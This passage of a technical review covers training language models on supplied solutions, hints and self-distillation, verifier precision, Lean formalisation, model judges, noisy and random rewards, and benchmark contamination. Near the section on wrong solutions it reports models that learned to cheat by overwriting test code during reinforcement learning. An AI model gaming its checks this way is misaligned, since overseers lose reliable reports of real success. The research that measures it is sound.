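| MFC: 22 new problems unsolved in 64 attempts, 1 attempt | 0.6% | 23.9% | 31.8% |
| MFC: 90 AIME problems, 256 attempts | 57.8% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| AdaBack: pairs of GSM8K problems joined together, 3B model | – | 0% | 49.2% |

POPE's row covers its training problems, so some of the gain could be specific to them, although its scores on new competition problems also rose. The second row covers only 22 problems, so the difference between 23.9% and 31.8% amounts to less than two problems. The AIME result is more convincing because hints let the model solve nine more problems than plain reinforcement learning did, and a smaller model also gained 10 points. Some of those answers may be guesses, but guessing would also help the model trained without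 hints.

Most of the gain in the last row doesn't require hints, since ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 42.7% on the same test. Amani and colleagues also found cases where AdaBack added nothing, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH. That model solved nearly all the training problems within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, so almost none were left for hints to help with.

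### Explanations written with the answer in view

Sometimes a trainer has the answer to a problem but no worked solution. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method, has the model write the solution itself. The model tries the problem without seeing the answer, and the trainer keeps its correct attempts. If the model fails, the trainer shows it the answer and has it write reasoning that leads there. The trainer then removes the answer from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on that reasoning as though the model had produced it unaided.

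Knowing the answer makes many problems easier. Someone who knows that a count comes to 117 can discard any approach that gives 118. But checking the final answer, the usual way to verify a solution, loses most of its value when the model has seen that answer, because the model can write it at the end of any argument. Reasoning backwards from the answer can also hide the difficult step. For example, an explanation may open with the right substitution without showing how a solver would have thought of it.

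A newer group of methods, self-distillation with privileged information, uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher copy sees the problem $x$ and a correct solution $z$, while the student copy sees only the problem. The student writes an answer $y$, and at each position the software compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token. In one common form, training reduces

$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

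where $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far and the teacher's probabilities stay fixed during the update.

Suppose the student assigns a useful step a probability of 0.1%, while the teacher, which is shown the solution, assigns it 40%. Training pushes the student towards 40% whether or not it sampled that step, so it learns something even from an answer that fails completely. The teacher's probabilities also apply to the student's own text, so the student doesn't have to imitate the style of a person or another model.

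The method depends on whether the model can use a solution it is shown. In Zhu and Han's table, Qwen3-1.7B solved 85% of its previously unsolved problems within eight attempts after reading the full solution, which suggests that a small model often can. The method also has the same weakness as hints, because a teacher that has seen the solution may skip checks and detours that a student without it would need.

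### When imitation fails

In the bit-row task, the model learned to copy the form of a solution without learning to solve the problem. After fine-tuning, it laid out every answer correctly but guessed the check bits.

Polished solutions can also leave out a skill the model needs, such as backing out of a dead end. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, analyse a model that searches a maze. A fork leads into $W$ corridors, only one of which contains the target. Each corridor has $K$ sections in a row, and $L$ parallel paths cross each section. A model that reaches the end of a wrong corridor has to walk all the way back. Each time it returns to the start of a section, one path leads further back and $L$ lead forward into the dead end again.

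The shortest correct routes never enter a wrong corridor, so a model fine-tuned on them doesn't learn to walk back and keeps choosing at random. Wei and Kim prove that its expected search time grows as $W L^K$. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for long walks reduces this to $WK$. With three corridors ($W$), ten sections ($K$) and five paths ($L$), the expected time falls from roughly 29 million to 30, ignoring constant factors. They also fine-tuned a fresh model on the reinforcement-trained model's walks, including the wrong turns, and it learned to go back just as efficiently.

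This may explain part of why R1's solutions made good training data while the human solutions in the POPE experiment harmed the model trained on them. R1 writes out its false starts and corrections, while people usually publish only the steps that worked. The experiments also differ in the amount of data and in the student models, so the maze can't show whether the false starts and corrections made the difference.

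A solution can also be too unfamiliar to the student. Wu and colleagues measured how well ProRL's base model could predict the reasoning of two stronger models on AIME 2024 problems that neither the base model nor ProRL had solved. R1's reasoning had a perplexity of 1.82, or an average token probability of 55%. Claude Sonnet 4's had a perplexity of 8.76, or 11%. The base model was itself distilled from R1, which probably explains much of the gap. After ProRL's training, the perplexities rose to 2.20 and 14.91, so reinforcement learning had made these outside solutions less predictable. Nobody fine-tuned on them to test whether the less familiar ones were harder to learn. But LUFFY's table of pushes shows why some methods would struggle with them. Fine-tuning does push hard on unlikely tokens, and it has to change the model more to fit unfamiliar solutions.

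Those larger changes can damage other abilities. In Wu and colleagues' matched comparison, the fine-tuned model solved 49 new olympiad problems but could no longer solve 25 others, and Qu and colleagues' model lost 14 points on AIME. Training with hints seems to do less damage, since the model trains only on text it wrote itself. Zhu and Han's model trained on only 128 mathematics problems, and its scores on two science benchmarks rose slightly.

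### Does distillation add ability or reveal it?

In some cases a supplied solution clearly teaches the model something new. The model in the bit-row experiment learned a rule it could not apply before and applied it to new inputs. The film quotation and the distilled models' results on *MATH-Beyond* support the same conclusion.

For ordinary mathematics, though, much of the gain may come from drawing out abilities the model already has. Starting Olmo's answer with the right word was enough to make it reason far better, and distilling a reasoning model into another model also teaches the second model how to open an answer, how long to continue and when to check its work.

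If a teacher's solutions add ability, they should help more than solutions that the student found itself by heavy sampling. If they mostly reveal ability the student already has, the student's own rare successes should work about as well. Setlur and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained their Llama model with hints from Qwen3-4B-Instruct instead of its own hints. The two sources were about equally effective, which favours the view that a teacher's solutions mostly reveal existing ability. But the test covered only problems that the Llama model had eventually solved, so it leaves open whether a teacher's solutions add ability on problems that the student would not solve in any practical number of attempts.

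Zhu and Han's fine-tuning result is weak evidence that teachers add little. Fine-tuning on full solutions to the same 128 problems that MFC used raised the average over nine benchmarks from 36.8% to 39.8%, while MFC raised it to 47.3%. They conclude that distillation doesn't explain MFC's gains. But 128 solutions is very few for fine-tuning, and MFC had both the solutions and 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison would have followed fine-tuning with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

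Qu and colleagues expect hints to stop working where a model lacks the knowledge that a problem requires. For example, a model that has never learned a theorem may not be able to continue from a hint that mentions it. For such problems, they suggest, the trainer may have to go back to using the solution as a training target, and find a way to avoid the memorisation and damage that fine-tuning caused in their experiment.

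## Checking that supplied solutions are correct

A trainer has to check outside solutions before fine-tuning a model on them. The model's own answers help with this on problems it often solves. If most of its samples end in 42 and the supplied solution ends in 17, the supplied solution is probably wrong. But on the problems that most need outside help, the model has few or no correct answers to compare with. In one of the 58 studies of verifier errors that Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey in *Checking the Checkers*, a model's most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems.

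Correct candidates are also rare on hard problems, and that alone can ruin the results of a good checker.

### How a good checker can let in mostly errors

Suppose 1% of candidate solutions are correct, and a checker accepts 95% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes 95 of the 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 95 of the 293 accepted solutions, or 32%, are correct. In general, if $p$ is the share of correct candidates and the checker accepts correct ones at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$,

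$$\Pr[\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}] = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

| Correct candidates | Correct among those the checker accepts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% |

Drawing more candidates doesn't make the accepted solutions more accurate. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that if a model keeps sampling until the checker accepts something, its accuracy approaches the checker's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. A stricter checker would help. If it accepted only half of the correct solutions but just 0.1% of the wrong ones, 83% of the solutions it accepted from the same candidates would be correct. Rejecting the other half of the correct solutions only means drawing more samples.

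*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in practice. The team ran an AI system on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open, and the system's built-in checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them and found 63 correct, or 31.5%. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant. The other 50 were valid solutions to a misread or faulty version of the problem, and many were trivial. The match with the 32% above is a coincidence, since nobody knows how many correct answers the checker rejected.

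A second checker with the same error rates can remove most of the wrong solutions that the first one accepted, if it makes different mistakes. It would pass about 90 of the 95 correct solutions and 4 of the 198 wrong ones, so about 96% of the remaining solutions would be correct. The gain shrinks quickly if both checkers tend to accept the same wrong solutions.

| Wrong solutions from the first round that the second checker also accepts | Correct after both checks |
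|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 96% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 100% (repeats every verdict) | 32% |

### When checking is easier than solving

Solving a hard Sudoku requires a search, while checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the same difference for chains of reasoning, where a solver has to discover a sequence of steps that leads to the goal but a checker only has to test whether each step follows. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap.

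A model can sometimes recognise solutions that it would almost never write. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for judges that score an answer by how many times more likely training has made it. Suppose training doubles the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to two in a billion and leaves the probabilities of wrong answers unchanged. The judge then ranks the correct answer first, but the model will still almost never produce it. In an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, models learned to check routes without learning to find them.

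The gap between checking and writing solutions also exists in difficult mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check the steps of their own solutions, then compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. If a model had approved every step, its accuracy would have equalled the share of steps that were correct. Each model must therefore have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones, though it could still have missed many errors.

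Checking is less promising for facts, because someone who doesn't know a date usually can't check it either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work that found no gap on one set of factual questions. Its own experiments with invented facts found one, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks.

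Models lose part of this advantage on hard problems because they often check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as checkers without giving them the right answers. The checkers rejected 49% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. In 39% of the wrong rejections on hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution.

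Wrong solutions from a strong model are harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models contradict themselves or make obvious errors, while strong ones carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. This is a problem for distillation, where the solutions usually come from the stronger model. If 1% of candidate solutions were correct and the checker accepted all of those, about 3% of the solutions it accepted would be correct at the first rejection rate, and about 1.2% at the second.

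### What each kind of checker certifies

| Checker | What a pass certifies | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer match | The answer equals the stored one | Faulty reasoning, lucky guesses, mistakes in the stored answer |
| Unit tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Failures on other inputs, programs built to fool the tests |
| Formal proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A statement that differs from the intended one |
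| Model judge | A model found no serious error | Polished mistakes, missing assumptions, tricks that sway the judge |
| Human expert | A specialist found no serious error | Subtle mistakes, disputes over rigour |

When answer matching makes a mistake, it is usually by rejecting a correct answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers missed 7 to 14% of correct answers on average. Such misses usually result from language, formatting and notation. They also depend heavily on the setup, with four configurations of common checkers accepting between 54% and 95% of the same correct answers written in other forms.

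That high precision applies only to the final answer. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collects more than 5,000 model-written proofs, of which human graders judged 43% correct. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that, on the problems where the comparison was possible, a right final answer was a poor guide to a valid proof. Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand for the same reason. A wrong argument with a right answer does little harm if the trainer only wants the answer, but fine-tuning on a worked solution also teaches the model the argument.

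When unit tests are wrong, it is usually because they accept an incorrect program, and how often this happens depends on who wrote the tests and for what purpose. *UTBoost* (2025) found 36 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs for models to fix. On those tasks, stronger tests showed that 28.4% of the passing fixes in one version of the collection were wrong, and 15.7% in another. Competition programmers write tests specifically to break bad programs, and those tests accept fewer incorrect ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) resubmitted 216 passing fixes to LeetCode's full hidden tests, which rejected only four. All these error rates are shares of accepted programs, so the same tests would have higher rates if fewer of the submitted programs were correct.

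A formal proof checker gives the strongest guarantee. Lean, the best-known one, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from what came before. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the three papers since withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code. Lean has had a bug that could let it accept a false proof, but a more common problem is code that proves a different statement from the paper's. According to a passage from the same post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries.

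### Formal statements that miss the meaning

Someone has to translate a problem into Lean before Lean can check a proof of it, and a small mistake in the translation changes the problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A translation that forgets to require a non-empty set is false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum. Lean won't accept any proof of it, so this mistake only wastes effort. Mistakes that make a problem easier are more dangerous, because a model can prove the easier version and still get full credit, as *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) points out. For example, a translation might cover only non-negative numbers when the original problem covered all real numbers.

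In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.2 agent translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations (87.2%) as well-formed, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of these differed in meaning from the original statements. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages greatly increased the number of translations that Lean accepted, but nearly half of the extra ones failed the check of meaning. Newer models do far better. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements, an automatic judge rejected 54 translations, but a review found real translation errors in only 4 of them.

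Software that translates a whole solution into Lean can repair mistakes in the solution. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, translated 2% of correct steps unfaithfully but 18% of incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student left out a matrix transpose, Lean rejected the translated step because the dimensions didn't match, and the software kept revising the step until it passed. A trainer who relied on this check would keep the student's faulty text.

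Software can easily detect some bad statements by looking for counterexamples or for assumptions that contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) built checks of both kinds, but finding many of the defects still required understanding what the statement was supposed to mean. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of open conjectures about number sequences, notes that mistranslated conjectures are probably easier to settle, which would make them overrepresented among successes. But in an earlier project on similar conjectures, human reviewers checked all 44 that a system had settled and found no mistranslations.

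### Model judges and human experts

Model judges are the most flexible checkers, but they usually lean towards accepting answers. On MATH-500, one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi found that a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. Some judges approve answers with no content. On average, Llama-3-70B approved 81% of answers that consisted only of a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, while OpenAI's o1 approved 6%.

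Newer judges are much better at reading proofs. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% that human graders achieved on a different set. But the chance that an accepted proof is correct also depends on how many of the candidates are correct, which was 36% in GPT-5's set. If GPT-5 erred equally often on correct and incorrect proofs, about 82% of the proofs it accepted there would be correct. With the same error rate, that would fall to about 8% if only one candidate in a hundred were correct. Judges may also miss a flaw, or identify it but barely penalise it. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes proofs that relied on a graph being connected without stating it. A human expert gave them half marks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9 out of 1.

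Human experts are scarce, and they don't always agree. Five mathematicians graded one of the Erdős solutions that Feng and colleagues collected. Four accepted it, and the fifth rejected it because the model had justified an important step only by calling it standard. Discussion did not resolve the disagreement.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding more model judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Suppose 1% of candidate solutions are correct and every judge accepts the same 1% of the wrong ones. Then at most about half of the unanimously accepted solutions are correct, however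 many judges vote.

Choosing judges from different developers reduces the overlap in their errors but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same architecture, but also when they are more accurate. Using different types of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and models built specifically to make decisions tended to err on the same items.

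Errors shared by the checker and the solver are just as damaging. Lu and colleagues found that checking helps less as the two become more alike. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or a related model, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from another family. Self-checking improved accuracy least, especially for reasoning models, which may already do much of their checking while they solve. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

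### What wrong solutions do to training

Wrong data does less harm in RLVR than in fine-tuning, as long as the errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified version of GRPO with a faulty verifier. They found that the direction of learning depends on

$$J = \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}] - \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}]$$

If $J$ is positive, the model improves, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it gets worse. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems, the model switched between improving and getting worse at $J = 0$, as predicted.

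A checker that is good enough for reinforcement learning can be far too weak for filtering supplied solutions. The checker from the first example has a nearly perfect $J$ of 0.93, but two thirds of the solutions it accepts are wrong. In RLVR, correct answers would get an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.02, compared with an overall average of about 0.03, so the updates would still favour correct answers. Fine-tuning on the accepted solutions doesn't make this comparison, and trains the model on 198 wrong solutions and 95 right ones with equal weight.

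Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose stored answers were the model's own mistakes. Earlier work had reported that such training was almost as good as training on correct answers, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in that dataset were right. They removed these and trained on the remaining 12,769 problems. The resulting model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the base model. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%.

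Mistakes by human annotators had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five base models were 5 to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

These experiments gave the model wrong final answers, not wrong worked solutions. A study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi comes closer to testing wrong solutions. The researchers fine-tuned six models on solutions of which 1.2% cheated the check, then used reinforcement learning in a setting where the models could overwrite the test code. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real success rate collapsed. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their real success rate stopped rising rather than collapsing. Fine-tuning only on solutions that were actually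 correct removed the cheating that models had picked up from the fine-tuning data.

### Checked synthetic data

When each generation of models trains on text from the one before, quality can decline as errors build up and variety disappears. Researchers call this model collapse, and one defence is to check the text before each round of training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this defence for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Filtering removes some of the noise in the synthetic data but can pull what remains towards the checker's bias. Whether retraining improves the model depends on that bias, how strict the filter is and how much synthetic data there is.

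The bias matters more over many rounds. Suppose each new model reproduces its training data exactly, and the checker accepts 95% of correct solutions. An error that the checker accepts 2% of the time becomes about 48 times rarer relative to correct solutions in each round, so it soon vanishes. But if the checker always accepts an error, that error becomes slightly more common each round, because the checker rejects some correct solutions and none of these wrong ones. If it starts at 5% of the data, it reaches 13% after 20 rounds.

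Training on a model's own majority vote can reward wrong answers. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Another method rewarded the majority answer only if a Lean proof verified it. Models trained this way averaged 35.4% over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for training with the true answers.

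### What makes a checker independent

A checker is independent of the source if it is no more likely to miss the source's mistakes than other mistakes. Different training data helps, and the easiest way to get it is to use a judge from another model family. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so this is the weakest form of independence.

Checking a solution by a different method is usually better. For the AIME problem about ordered pairs described earlier, a short program can try all 40,401 pairs of integers and count those that satisfy the equation. It would reject the wrong answer, 118, however convincing the algebra looked, because it doesn't use the algebra. It checks only the number, so someone would still have to check the argument. Tests are less reliable when a model writes them. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62% of the replacement tests a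 model wrote were so defective that they rejected the reference solution.

A formal proof allows the strongest check, since Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. The problem can still be mistranslated into Lean. A person or a separate system can write the formal statement before seeing any solution, so that the translator can't adjust the problem to suit the proof.

Trainers can measure how independent two checkers are on problems with known answers. They collect wrong solutions that the first checker accepted and count how many the second accepts too. If the second checker accepts 2% of wrong solutions in general but half of these, the two are far from independent. The test requires many wrong solutions, because a first checker that accepts 2% of them yields only 100 from 5,000. These solutions also need to come from the same source the checkers will be used on and from problems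 of similar difficulty, since both affect how many errors a checker misses.

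## Contamination: leaked answers and unwanted traits

Even correct solutions can spoil an experiment. Suppose a model fails a problem a thousand times, trains on supplied solutions to similar problems, and then solves it. The model may have learned a new method, or the test answer may have been in its pretraining data or among the supplied solutions. If another model wrote those solutions, the student may also have picked up some of that model's habits along with its mathematics. Checking the solutions for correctness won't detect leaked answers or copied habits, because the solutions can be correct in both cases.

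### Test questions in the pretraining data

Developers pretrain their models on text from the web, which includes many benchmark problems with worked solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorised such problems by showing them only the first part of each one. In one example, the prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition word for word (that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power), then gave the correct answer, 7. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60% of its text.

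| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets came out after the Qwen2.5 models, so the zeros suggest the models weren't just good at guessing how problems end. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination on MATH, because the benchmark's training and validation problems are so similar.

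Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, about the same share as it could complete. It may have recalled the rest of each question and then worked out the answer, so the test shows that the problems leaked but not how many answers the model had memorised.

Leaks can distort the comparison between base and trained models in two ways. A base model that has partly memorised an answer will sometimes produce it, which raises its pass@k and makes RLVR seem to add nothing. If training then makes that answer more frequent, pass@1 rises and the model seems to reason better. Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models and several of these benchmarks for their crossing curves. But one of their clearest gaps in favour of a base model was on Minerva, where the 7-billion-parameter model could complete only one problem in 272, so leaks alone are unlikely to explain the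 crossing curves.

Some newer models can recite most of a test set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models by letting them keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote the next questions in the benchmark, in order and with their answers, and it reproduced a misspelling in one programming task. It wrote out 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, compared with 9% and 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

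The researchers then rescored the models, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This method penalizes ERNIE too heavily, since it could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen the answers. But the method also misses any answer that a model remembers but doesn't recite.

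### Gains from random rewards

Leaked problems may help explain a strange result about RLVR. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the verifier with other reward rules.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
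| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Coin tosses and wrong answers mostly did nothing for Llama and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse.

The gains look smaller against a fairer baseline. Shao and colleagues used a score of 49.4% for the untrained model. According to Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, critics put that model's real score at 64.3%. From that baseline, coin-toss rewards added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one given worked examples in its prompt, which require no further training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the base models' scores, so part of the apparent gain came from learning the format.

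Shao and colleagues trace the effect of coin-toss rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which blocks further pushes in one direction once a token's probability has moved too far that way. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes should roughly cancel. If the limit is 20% of the starting probability, a token that starts at 50% can reach the limit on either side, at 40% or 60%, so the blocked pushes balance out. A token that starts at 85% can reach only the lower limit, 68%, because the upper one would be 102%. Below 68%, clipping blocks downward pushes but allows upward ones, and nothing offsets this at the top. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely.

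For Qwen2.5-Math, one likely habit was reasoning in Python code without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. If both accuracies had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points, so the habit accounts for well under half of the 21.4-point gain.

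Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to leaked problems instead. They argue that training teaches the model the answer format and makes it more likely to give answers it remembers. The original results partly support this. Rewards assigned by coin toss raised the score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, every reward except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

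To test the idea on problems that could not have leaked, they wrote software that generates random arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of five steps each, and separately on 700 of ten steps. The answers are long decimals that the model would almost never match exactly, so they gave partial credit:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

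Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the true value and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If the true value is 100, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75. With this reward the model improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 samples from the base model. With random rewards it made no reliable progress, and with the reward inverted it quickly collapsed.

They conclude that leaked answers caused the gains on MATH-500. However, besides being new to the model, random arithmetic needs no interpretation and almost no choice of method, so a useful habit such as writing code may have had less opportunity to help than on competition problems. Also, beating the best of 16 samples is weak evidence of a new ability.

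Clay and colleagues connect the effect to the choice of training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 general conversation prompts. The mathematics problems raised its scores on MATH and AMC, while the general prompts barely changed its MATH score and lowered its AMC score. They suggest that repeated training on a narrow set pushes a model towards answers it already favours, which helps if those answers are right. They think a broad set rewards all kinds of behaviour and so makes the model's output more random.

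The explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo 3. After training with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, while its scores for general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only 2 or 3 points. The model already favoured correct answers on GSM8K, so strengthening its preferences should not have lowered its score so much. The two sets of prompts also differ in both size and breadth, so it is hard to separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

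*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on prompts that asked it to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a final line, but had random tokens in place of the problem. After 500 steps of random rewards, the model's score on held-out problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. This training can't have prompted the model to recall particular questions. It may have taught the model to follow the instruction, which would be enough to bring out skills it already had.

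Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping rules. Some researchers also calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter. Whatever the cause, a reward decided by coin toss contains no information about which answers are correct, so a model can gain 20 points on an old benchmark without its trainer teaching it any mathematics.

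### Leaks that arrive with supplied solutions

Test answers can also enter the training data through the solutions a trainer supplies. A teacher model that has memorised a benchmark may reproduce its solutions, a public collection of problems may include the test set, and a hint may come from a test solution. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in a reinforcement learning dataset for OLMo 3. OLMo 3's developers had used ZebraLogic to report the model's abilities, and have since fixed the error.

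A simple text filter should catch copies like these. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical one. The filter splits every benchmark item into overlapping runs of eight tokens and searches the training documents for the same runs, giving rare runs more weight than common ones. The developers then remove documents that match too closely. They say this won't find paraphrases or translations.

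The AIME problem about ordered pairs could easily get past a filter if someone rewrote it as "How many points with integer coordinates in the square $|x|, |y| \le 100$ satisfy $12x^2 = xy + 6y^2$?" The answer is still 117, but the two versions have no run of eight words in common. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, online discussions and distilled samples can also point to an answer after a filter has removed the question.

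Spiesberger and colleagues searched OLMo 3's training data for disguised copies of test items by comparing meanings, using a language model as the judge. They counted a training item as a match if it posed the same task as a test item, posed a more general one, or supplied the key idea. They found matches for all of MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces competition problems. The best published filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces matches. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces matches and less than 1% of the MBPP matches.

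Some of this may not count as contamination. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions. A model that learned the technique from those examples has learned to program in the ordinary way.

The fine-tuning experiments are stronger evidence. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, training on reworded copies of half the questions raised accuracy by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. Training on the most similar items that weren't copies barely changed accuracy. Accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when copies made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the estimated natural rate. Scores on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but the model was close to guessing on those. Holding back half of a benchmark therefore gives poor protection if the other half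 has leaked.

Some developers now also filter by meaning. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data for paraphrases, translations and other items derived from benchmark questions. The developers removed 20,671 samples, which made up only about 0.09% of the data but matched questions in 22 of 30 benchmarks.

### Finding a leak after reinforcement learning

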